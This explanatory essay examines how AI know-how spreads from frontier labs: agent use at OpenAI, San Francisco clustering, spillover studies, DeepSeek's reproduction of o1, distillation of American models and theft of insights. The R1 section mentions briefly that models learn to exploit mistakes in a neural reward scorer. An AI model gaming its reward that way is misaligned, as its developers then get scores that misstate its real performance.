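*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. In January, Kevin Roose wrote of San Franciscans putting teams of agents in charge of their lives, so the keenest hobbyists may well have been ahead of the typical OpenAI researcher. Commenting on OpenAI's figures, Willison wrote that agentic engineering took off there in 2026 "like pretty much everyone else".

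Usage then grew steeply. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the researcher at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. By mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

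An outside company would have to pay those prices. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days cost $600,000, more than most firms pay the programmer. Much of the labs' lead in practice therefore comes from their larger budgets. An engineer in New York can read how to run 16 agents but may not be allowed to try it, or at least not for long.

Money isn't the whole explanation, because use also grew faster among OpenAI's researchers than among its other teams. Research may involve more work that suits agents. People also need time to learn to use the tools. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. It attributed part of the gain to people learning to use the models better and moving to work where AI helps more. That part would take time to reproduce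 in New York even with the same models and budget.

OpenAI's staff have learned, among other things, which jobs to hand over to agents. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the period, so the rise doesn't come only from better models and may partly reflect better judgement about what to delegate.

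Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, apparently because researchers were taking their problems to agents instead. People still set the direction. In interviews about GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited every central idea to humans, though for GPT-6.2 Astra some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

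Outsiders could read summaries of OpenAI's practice three to seven weeks after the fact. The company published its mid-August figures on 6 September and its October figures on 18 November. A New York engineer could learn from these summaries that agents are good at watching training runs, but not which instructions, tools and checks made them good at it.

### Will the lead grow?

Competition has been shortening the time between training a model and releasing it. Shlegeris doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Even a company that holds a model back may not keep its lead for long. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at cyberattacks as the unreleased Mythos and came first in the British government's tests of individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.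 Outsiders without access to Mythos could then use a model with roughly the same cyber skills.

Lab employees' lead over informed outsiders may grow because AI now helps to build AI. A company whose models speed up its own research gives competitors the same help when it sells them, so it has a reason to hold them back. Delaney and Acharya made this argument in 2025 and pointed to an assistant that Google had trained on its own data and kept for its engineers. Shlegeris expects a company to hold back models for this reason only if it is confident of being well ahead, because otherwise it would lose customers to a rival with a similar product. A company may also delay a release because the model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and competitors' products then put less pressure on the company to release it.

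How much the labs have sped up therefore matters, but it is still uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

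OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. OpenAI measured progress at the frontier since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on an index created by Epoch AI, a research organisation. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and methods differ, but METR's figure for Anthropic, even if it is correct, doesn't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

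When progress is faster, the same lag in months leaves outsiders further behind in capability. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a 2.5-month lag is a gap of about 3 points. At OpenAI's rate the gap is 3.4 points, and at 1.9 times the old rate of 14 points a year it would be about 5.5.

The lag in months doesn't seem to be growing yet. The 2026 leads in the table range from about one to four months, all shorter than those for GPT-4 and o1, though the table would miss any model that a lab is still hiding. The lag could grow because public products have become a worse guide to what the labs have. Shlegeris expects companies to sell more finished products, such as coding agents, which teach outsiders less about the underlying model. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos,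 and otherwise continued at the same rate. That conclusion became indefensible only when METR added the unreleased models to the graph.

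## Why do AI developers cluster in San Francisco, and does being there spread know-how?

If know-how spreads from OpenAI and Anthropic through informal conversation, it probably reaches other people in San Francisco first. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when know-how passes to people or firms that did not pay for it, often because they are nearby. An engineer in New York who can't get a job at a frontier lab might still gain something by moving close to one. The size of that gain depends on how concentrated AI development is, and on whether being nearby spreads know-how at all.

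### Money is more concentrated than people

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for a stake. San Francisco firms are often said to receive about 60% of American venture capital for AI. The figure appears to come from *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (Egan, 2026), in which the city's chief economist calculated it for 2023 to 2025 from PitchBook, a database of private companies.

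Other estimates differ a lot. The Los Angeles Times' *A new gold rush?* (2025) and the property firm CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026) also used PitchBook. TechBriefly (2026) cited figures from Crunchbase, a rival database, and the business blog SaaStr cited figures from Carta, which makes software that start-ups use to track their shares.

| Source | Database | Place | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
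| Egan | PitchBook | City of San Francisco | 2023–2025 | 60% of US AI venture capital |
| Los Angeles Times | PitchBook | San Francisco, Oakland and Fremont | January to 5 August 2025 | 46.6% of US AI venture capital |
| CBRE | PitchBook | Bay Area | Since 2020 | 80% of US AI venture capital |
| TechBriefly | Crunchbase | Bay Area | 2025 | About 60% of global AI funding |
| SaaStr | Carta | Bay Area | July 2025 to June 2026 | 51.5% of AI venture capital |

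The metropolitan area's 46.6% can be lower than Egan's 60% for the city inside it because the two figures cover different periods, and a few huge deals can change the share a lot. Companies in the area raised about $29 billion for AI in the first half of 2025. One more $10 billion round for a San Francisco company would have increased the area's share to roughly 54%.

The databases also differ on amounts. Egan said in April 2026 that San Francisco's share was nearly $190 billion in 2025 (Mission Local, 2026), while Crunchbase counted $166 billion for the whole United States that year.

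According to Crunchbase, the Bay Area received about 60% of the world's AI funding in 22% of the deals, so its average deal was about five times as large as the average elsewhere. Much of the concentration comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, choosing to locate there. In April 2026 they were together worth nearly $2 trillion, while San Francisco's 91 other AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) were worth about $600 billion, according to *San Francisco, AI capital of the world, is an economic laggard*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Gil (2026), in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, put 91% of the market value of the world's private AI companies in the Bay Area.

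Investment databases such as PitchBook usually record where a company has its head office, so funding listed under San Francisco can pay engineers who work in New York or elsewhere. Mission Local reported that tech companies based in San Francisco paid 44% of their payroll there in 2021 and 11% in 2024. Those are mostly older companies, and the AI labs may well keep more of their staff in the city.

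AI workers are more spread out than AI money. CBRE counts tech workers every year and uses LinkedIn profiles to identify those with AI skills. The figures below come from CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), CBRE's report from the previous year, CBRE's *Which markets have the most tech talent* (2026) and The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco*, except for the count of research output, which comes from AI World's *Mapping the US AI ecosystem* (2026).

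| Measure | Bay Area | New York area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with AI skills, 2026 | Nearly 99,000 | Nearly 68,000 | CBRE |
| Workers with AI skills, 2025 | 76,079 | 47,245 | CBRE |
| Share of tech workers with AI skills, 2026 | 26% | 17% | CBRE |
| All tech workers, 2025 | 375,730 | 394,300 | The Next Web |
| AI research output, 2025 | 996 (San Jose 562, San Francisco 434) | 661 | AI World |

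New York's AI workforce grew 44% over the year and the Bay Area's grew 30%, but the gap between them still widened from about 29,000 people to about 31,000. CBRE counted 61,497 AI-skilled workers in the Bay Area in 2024, so the Bay Area passed New York's current total about a year and a half before New York reached it.

That is a lag in headcount, which may have little to do with knowledge. The counts are also unreliable, because a programmer can be counted as AI-skilled just by adding a skill to a LinkedIn profile. According to CBRE's *Rapid Growth of AI-Related Jobs Strengthens Top North American Markets* (2026), the number of AI-skilled tech workers in the United States and Canada grew by 45% in a year, which is more people than universities and employers can have trained from scratch.

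New York's AI workers also do somewhat different work. *New York added 30,640 tech workers in 3 years, surpassing San Francisco* (Estrada, 2026) attributes part of the city's growth to Wall Street's demand for AI talent. Engineers who build a bank's fraud detector and engineers who train frontier models both count as AI-skilled.

The Washington think tank Brookings (2021) sorted 384 metropolitan areas by seven measures of AI activity, including conference papers, patents and job postings. San Francisco and San Jose had about a quarter of the country's AI papers, patents and companies. Together with 13 "early adopters", including New York, they had about two thirds of all AI activity. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) used 14 measures and again put San Francisco and San Jose alone in the top group, "Superstars", with New York among 28 "Star Hubs". The Bay Area had 13% of AI job postings,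 and the top 30 areas together had 67%, according to the education newsletter Work Shift.

Fifteen places made up two thirds of the total in 2021, and 30 places did in 2025. In Route Fifty's *Usual cities dominate AI readiness, but more are rising*, Mark Muro, who worked on the 2025 study, said he saw "quite legitimate diffusion" alongside the Bay Area's dominance. But the 2021 total included papers, patents and companies, which are probably more concentrated than job postings, so some of the apparent spread comes from the change of measure. New kinds of AI work may also start out concentrated. *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023) found that six metropolitan areas, including San Francisco and New York, accounted for nearly half of the first year's job postings for generative AI.

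### Why founders go there

Hong, Hsu and Subramanian (2024) found that AI entrepreneurs favour places with potential for knowledge spillovers and with specialists to hire. Finance seemed to matter less. But Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, found that countries with more venture capital have more AI companies, after allowing for the size of the economy and its research spending. Both results could be right if investors follow founders.

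Some founders say being there helps them learn. Vipul Ved Prakash runs Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI and has an office in San Francisco's Design District. He said several customers had moved in next door and that they solve problems together much more easily in person, according to *Η Silicon Valley… αλλάζει* on the Greek news site Newsbomb. František Dalecký, a Czech entrepreneur, told e15's *Z AI mánie vzešla nejrychleji rostoucí firma světa* that he could learn an incredible amount in California in a month. These stories are weak evidence of how much anyone learns, because people who have paid San Francisco rents are likely to say it was worth it. Dalecký was on his third visit in a year, partly for market research, so an engineer may be able to get much of the benefit without moving.

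### How nearness could spread know-how

Job changes probably spread the most know-how. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for a start-up remembers what worked and what didn't, and the latter is often more useful. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, a competitor in the same city.

California law makes such moves unusually easy. Since 1872 it has voided nearly all non-compete clauses, contract terms that bar workers from joining or starting a rival for some time after they leave. New York courts have enforced those they considered reasonable, and in December 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have banned most of them. If a lab employee's private information gives only about 2.5 months' advance notice, as Shlegeris guessed, most of it would be out of date by the end of a one-year clause, though the employee's working habits would still be useful.

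*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed employers about as often as those in Silicon Valley, as one would expect if the cause were California law, which makes noncompete agreements unenforceable. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

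Chance meetings are the most commonly mentioned way that know-how spreads, and there is some evidence for them. Shared suppliers and investors could also spread it. A company that prepares training data for several AI developers, or an investor with stakes in ten start-ups, sees the same problem many times and can pass on a fix without saying who found it. Egan's chart of the local industry includes Scale AI and Databricks, which sell data services and tools, alongside labs and application makers. However, these suppliers also have customers in New York, so sharing know-how through them probably depends less on distance than chance meetings do.

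### What the studies found

In *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) used patent citations to trace how know-how spreads. Patents list the earlier patents they build on, so a citation is a rough sign that know-how passed from one inventor to another. The economists took American patents from 1975 and 1980, found the later patents that cited them, and paired each citing patent with a control from the same technology class and about the same time. The controls account for the fact that inventors in the same field often live near each other anyway. The citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the original patents several times as often as the controls did, even when companies' citations of their own patents were left out. The effect slowly faded as the patents aged, so inventors further away did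 catch up.

The result depends on how well the controls match. *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (Thompson and Fox-Kean, 2005) used finer technology classes and no longer found the effect within the United States, though inventors still favoured patents from their own country. Even if the original result is right, it describes inventors who had no web, shared code or video calls. Much of the know-how that matters in AI, such as why a training run failed, also never appears in patents.

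Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, tested a claim people make about San Francisco, that meeting in person spreads knowledge between firms. They used smartphone location data to measure how often workers from different Silicon Valley firms were in the same place at the same time, and compared this with how often the firms cited each other's patents. Firms whose workers crossed paths more often cited each other more. Firms that already have research in common will arrange more meetings, so the study tried to isolate chance encounters, and still found an effect. Phone data can't show whether two people in a café spoke, however, and the study doesn't compare Silicon Valley with New York, where chance encounters are also common.

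*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed about 110,000 inventors and found that those who moved to a city with more inventors in their field produced more patents afterwards. People often move because their careers are going well, so Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became less productive too.

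A modestly larger cluster makes inventors only slightly more productive. Moretti estimates that a cluster 10% larger raises an inventor's yearly patents by about 0.7%. The Bay Area has about 46% more AI-skilled workers than New York, which would make an engineer there between 2% and 3% more productive. This estimate is crude because it applies a finding about patents to AI engineering, and it depends on who counts as part of the cluster. If only people who work on frontier models count, the Bay Area's cluster might be ten times the size of New York's, and the same formula gives a productivity gain of about 17%.

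### Strong AI work elsewhere

Plenty of good AI work happens far from San Francisco, at developers such as Google DeepMind in London, Mistral in Paris, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI in Beijing. Rishabh and Shreeti counted 1,246 companies worth over $500 million that produce AI or the hardware and services behind it. Nearly 700 were in the United States, about 250 in China, 59 in the euro area and 40 in the United Kingdom. The Bay Area, New York and London together have nearly half of the private AI companies in the world's top 25 markets, according to CoStar News' *The world's AI gateway cities* (2026).

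Labs in London, Beijing and Hangzhou show that AI developers can do well without the in-person contact San Francisco offers, since know-how also travels through papers, published models and returning employees. But these cities have AI clusters of their own, and DeepSeek's engineers may learn a lot from their neighbours, so the labs' success does little to show that being near other developers is unimportant.

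Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, measured how far AI work has spread within each country. They trained a language model to pick out AI patents. Then they defined each country's early hubs as the ten places with the most AI patents in the first five years of data, and calculated for each year:

share from outside the early hubs = (new AI patents from everywhere else) ÷ (all new AI patents)

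In the United States the share rose from 28% around 1980 to about 48% in 2010, then stayed near 50% until the data end in 2023. In China it doubled from about 13% in 2005 to about 26% and was still rising. In both countries AI patents remained more concentrated than other patents.

Fang and colleagues describe the American pattern as both broadly distributed and anchored in early hubs. Both descriptions are fair, because half of the patents come from ten of the country's several hundred metropolitan areas and the rest come from elsewhere in the country.

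The measure may exaggerate the spread, because the list of American hubs dates from around 1980. The paper lists Seattle as a later hub, so Microsoft's and Amazon's patents there presumably count as diffusion, though they come from two giant companies in one city. However, Fang and colleagues place each patent at its owner's address, so an invention by a Google engineer in New York probably counts for California. Patents also provide little information about the newest labs, since the biggest American holders are established companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

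### Would moving help an engineer from New York?

Moving to San Francisco would make almost no difference to how soon the engineer got public news, but it would probably bring some rumours earlier. A newcomer who didn't join a lab would not get Shlegeris's 2.5 months, but could get part of the lead Shlegeris already has over ordinary engineers after making the right friends. A few weeks' notice of some releases seems a reasonable guess. Many of the rumours would be of little use, and some would be wrong.

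Working practice is worth more and lasts longer. It includes how a team checks the output of its agents, which tools people have quietly stopped using, and what isn't worth trying. Engineers mostly learn these things by working together, so the employer should matter more than the city. Someone who left a New York bank for a San Francisco insurer would have better conversations about AI after work, but their working day would be much the same. San Francisco's advantage is that engineers there can switch between more frontier labs and AI start-ups without moving home or, in most cases, waiting out a non-compete clause. Over several years, that could add up to a lead of months in working practice, but none of the studies measures it.

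Many programmers list their city on public code-sharing sites, which also date every change they make. A researcher could use these records to compare how soon programmers started using new AI tools before and after moving from New York to San Francisco, and do the same for those who moved the opposite way. If San Francisco itself makes people adopt tools earlier, those who leave should become slower to adopt them.

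## How does know-how reach developers in other countries?

Engineers in Hangzhou can't pick up rumours at parties in San Francisco. Yet in January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that did about as well on a hard mathematics exam as o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. Some of the know-how behind R1 came from abroad, and DeepSeek's staff worked out the rest themselves.

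### Papers, podcasts and published weights

Research papers usually give the most detail. A good one describes the method, the settings and the results, and an engineer in any country can read it on the day it appears. But it tends to leave out the training data and most of the failed attempts, and a company can decide not to publish at all. *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) is an interview with that podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli. Wang said outsiders knew less and less about the big labs and still didn't know the size of GPT-4. Google DeepMind published many papers but kept its models private. Anthropic published research on how its models work inside, but nothing on how it had built Claude.

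Podcasts and newsletters fill some of the gap with gossip. The programmer George Hotz had revealed on Wang and Fanelli's show that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a design that splits a model into parts and runs only some of them for each piece of text. Researchers already knew the design from published work, so the news was that OpenAI had used it in its best model. Listeners still lacked the people needed to make such a model run. Fanelli said these included experts in algorithms, systems engineering and hardware. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is also a mixture of experts, with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek's engineers may well have got the idea from papers alone.

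Open weights let developers in other countries run a model, adapt it, or copy its design and train a new one. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, then eight months old, reached the top of a ranking of open models with a system that drew on Meta's LLaMA, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. If so, it used Meta's design but not its trained weights.

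Weights don't include the training data or the reasons for the design, so a developer who only adapts them has to wait for the next release. Jenny Xiao, an investor, told the newspaper that many Chinese companies adapted Western models because the models they built from scratch were "not very good". When OpenAI cut off China's access in July 2024, most Chinese programmers who wanted an open model turned to Meta's. Within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had open models among the world's best, according to Tobin in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. By July 2026 prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

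### GPT-3 and the value of knowing that something works

Sometimes the most useful thing a competitor can learn is that an expensive idea works. The best study of this is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from Rethink Priorities. It traces the spread of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, and eight similar models.

DeepMind produced a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta was the first to deliberately copy GPT-3 successfully and publish the result, 23 months after the paper. Researchers could download Meta's model, OPT-175B, if Meta approved their request.

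Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were held back because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. For everyone else, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who had trained large models. Algorithms weren't much of an obstacle, because OpenAI and others had published most of the important ones.

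Followers also spent less. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing power for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on its copy. Both estimates are rough (the 90% interval for OpenAI's spending is $15 million to $130 million), but Meta clearly benefited from better chips and from software that others had made public.

Cottier ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the things that sped up the spread, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. In a later comment, he guessed that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of this came from the paper, the hype or inside information.

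Written details probably helped beginners most. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI, an independent collective, would have finished its own smaller model about two months sooner, while Meta would have saved only about two weeks.

Publication dates can make a lag look longer than it was. Cottier estimated that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. During that time, an outsider relying on published papers would have thought OpenAI was still ahead of DeepMind.

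### From o1 to R1

OpenAI shared much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. On 12 September 2024 it released a preview version and published *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing before answering, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and more time to think. On the AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. When OpenAI (2024) updated its safety documentation for o1 that December, it described the training in the same general terms.

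Outsiders could therefore infer that the approach worked, that it involved reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and that using more computing power would improve the results. They had to guess how OpenAI rewarded the model and where the training problems came from. *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 roadmap for reproducing o1, emphasized search, in which a system generates many candidate solutions and the model then learns from the results. It also recommended detailed rewards to guide the model.

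DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be simpler. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain, the team started from V3's base model, which had learned to predict text but not to answer questions. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates answers written by people, because they thought human examples might limit what it could discover. They then gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems with answers that a computer could check, and had it try each problem 16 times. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for laying out the reasoning in the required format. The team compared each attempt with the others on the same problem:

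advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, compares a model's attempts within a group, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Older methods used a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should do, and GRPO saves a lot of memory and computing power by doing without one. DeepSeek also decided against using a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

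The first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training. It learned to write longer answers and to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the team trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which cut the AIME score to 59.0%. They then ran more reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and trained the model on about 800,000 further examples, most of them correct answers that an earlier version had written. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1, which scored 79.8%.

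| What a developer needed to know | What OpenAI had disclosed about o1 | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it works | Yes, with scores | Confirmed it |
| General approach | Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | The same |
| What to reward | Not disclosed | Correct answers and the right format, checked by fixed rules |
| How to update the model | Not disclosed | GRPO |
| How to get readable reasoning | Not disclosed | A few thousand examples and a reward for using one language |

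R1 beat o1 by less than one question on the AIME, a 15-question math exam, and trailed it on graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.5% to o1's 77.3%. These results are close enough to say that DeepSeek had largely caught up with o1 in a little over four months, without access to OpenAI's training method. DeepSeek then published its own method and R1's weights, so the next developer had much less to rediscover.

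DeepSeek took more than four months to work out the method, however, since its researchers had published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1. Measured from November 2023, when OpenAI already had an early form of its method, DeepSeek was about 14 months behind. Similar scores also don't prove that the two companies used similar methods. R1 shows that a developer could reach o1's level without elaborate search, but OpenAI may still have used such search.

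R1 may also have benefited from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They deny including such answers on purpose, but their denial covers only the base model's training data. R1's later training stages reused some of the data that had turned V3 into a chatbot.

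The two cases suggest that secrecy matters less than one might expect. OpenAI published much of how it made GPT-3, yet the first open copy took 23 months. OpenAI published very little about o1, but the first open model to match it took only about four months. It seems to have mattered more what other developers already had to build on. Copying GPT-3 meant paying for an enormous training run from scratch, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it was already building. But there were also far more well-funded developers by 2024, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

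### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. DeepSeek used its own R1 model this way to train smaller ones. The dispute between the United States and China is about companies that use a competitor's model as the teacher. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to develop competing ones, but distillation itself is not illegal.

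Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, appeals to developers short of chips because one expensive answer can be used many times, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, whose investigation appears in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described improving one of Alibaba's models with about 5,000 of o1's answers, which they translated to make 10,750 training examples in two languages. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

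In distillation, a student model learns how a teacher model responds to the questions in the training set, but not how the teacher's developer trained it. The student's developer may therefore not know how to make the next improvement. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but said the copies couldn't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

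On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation more specific by naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said these companies were using it to keep closing the gap without paying for the research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

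The agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against American models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Claude, since late 2024, a period that includes the months when it was finishing R1, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it had ordered them. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of the distilled data. The figure was misleading even without that omission. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that it covered only V3's final training run, and they cite analysts who put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

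A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Chinese officials had been less combative in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

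The same official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side had a reason to favour its own account. The more than 300 papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed are good evidence that distillation is common in China, but not of how much it improves the models. A Chinese developer could measure that by training the same model with and without answers from American models, but none seems to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

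The agencies accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces into which models divide text. A company that collected that many from a strong American model could have filled a dataset like the one DeepSeek used in R1's later training, whose 800,000 examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens. But V3's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many, so distilled answers on that scale could have made up only a tiny fraction of its training.

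Distillation therefore probably helps a lot in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and write code, and only a little before that. The American official who called it the "main reason" could still be right, since the last stages add a lot of skill. However, most of R1-Zero's gain in mathematics came from checking the model's attempts against known answers, which doesn't require an American model, so "one factor among several" is the safer description on the available evidence.

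### Theft, and why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Know-how can also cross borders through theft. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Cottier left espionage out of his study because it didn't seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models.

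A thief could take a model's weights or the ideas behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ideas algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code on laptops, in documents and messages, and in the heads of everyone who needs them for their job. Some also take very few words to explain. Experts at a RAND workshop in San Francisco said the idea behind the transformer, the design nearly all language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

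Some insights are also easier than others to detect from a released product. Users of o1 could see that it reasoned before answering, so OpenAI could not sell the model without revealing the basic idea. But a trick that makes training 10% cheaper is not obvious from the product, so a competitor might never learn of it.

A lab can protect its insights by dividing them up so that few people know all of them. At the lower levels of protection in RAND's framework, this mostly means sharing each insight only with the teams that need it. Stopping the most capable governments from stealing insights could require shielded rooms, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Researchers would then find it much harder to combine ideas from different teams, which is how a lot of research gets done. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would have serious drawbacks but disagreed about whether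 it was worth it.

Stolen weights are useful immediately but go out of date. Fanelli observed that GPT-4 was about two years old, so a thief who got it running would start two years behind. A thief with few chips also couldn't serve many customers. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Stealing that technique before its publication would have made all the thief's later models more useful, though it would not have provided a working chatbot.

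### Do the labs have lasting secrets?

Wang thought that any valuable idea would get out, because the people who understand it talk to each other and change jobs. Shlegeris similarly thinks the labs have few important technical secrets. The opposing view is that followers remain behind even when they know the ideas, because they lack skill, data or computing power. Fanelli compared AI with the Soviet chip industry, which copied Western products but not the process of making them, so it soon fell behind again. Wang partly agreed, saying that even a spy who had read OpenAI's emails would miss the hard-won expertise in running huge clusters of chips.

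Fanelli wrongly expected open-weight developers to struggle to beat GPT-4, because he thought only long experimentation would reveal everything that goes into such a model. Within a year of the interview's publication, DeepSeek was competing with the leading American models. Its success doesn't show that skill is unimportant, because DeepSeek had engineers who had done that experimentation themselves. Fanelli probably judged correctly what it takes to build a frontier model but underestimated how many organisations could do it.

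Developers can make up for some missing skill by spending more on computing power. Cottier estimated that a team with about $2 million to spend on it would have needed talent and hardware found only at the top three to seven labs to copy GPT-3. With about $10 million, the team could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough.

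Computing power can also make up for missing ideas. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are four months out of date needs about 1.4 times as much computing power to match the leader, and one a year behind needs nearly three times as much. A rich company with plenty of chips can supply the extra computing power, but a Chinese company under American export controls may not be able to. The labs' secrecy therefore probably holds back the Chinese company more than it would Google or Meta.

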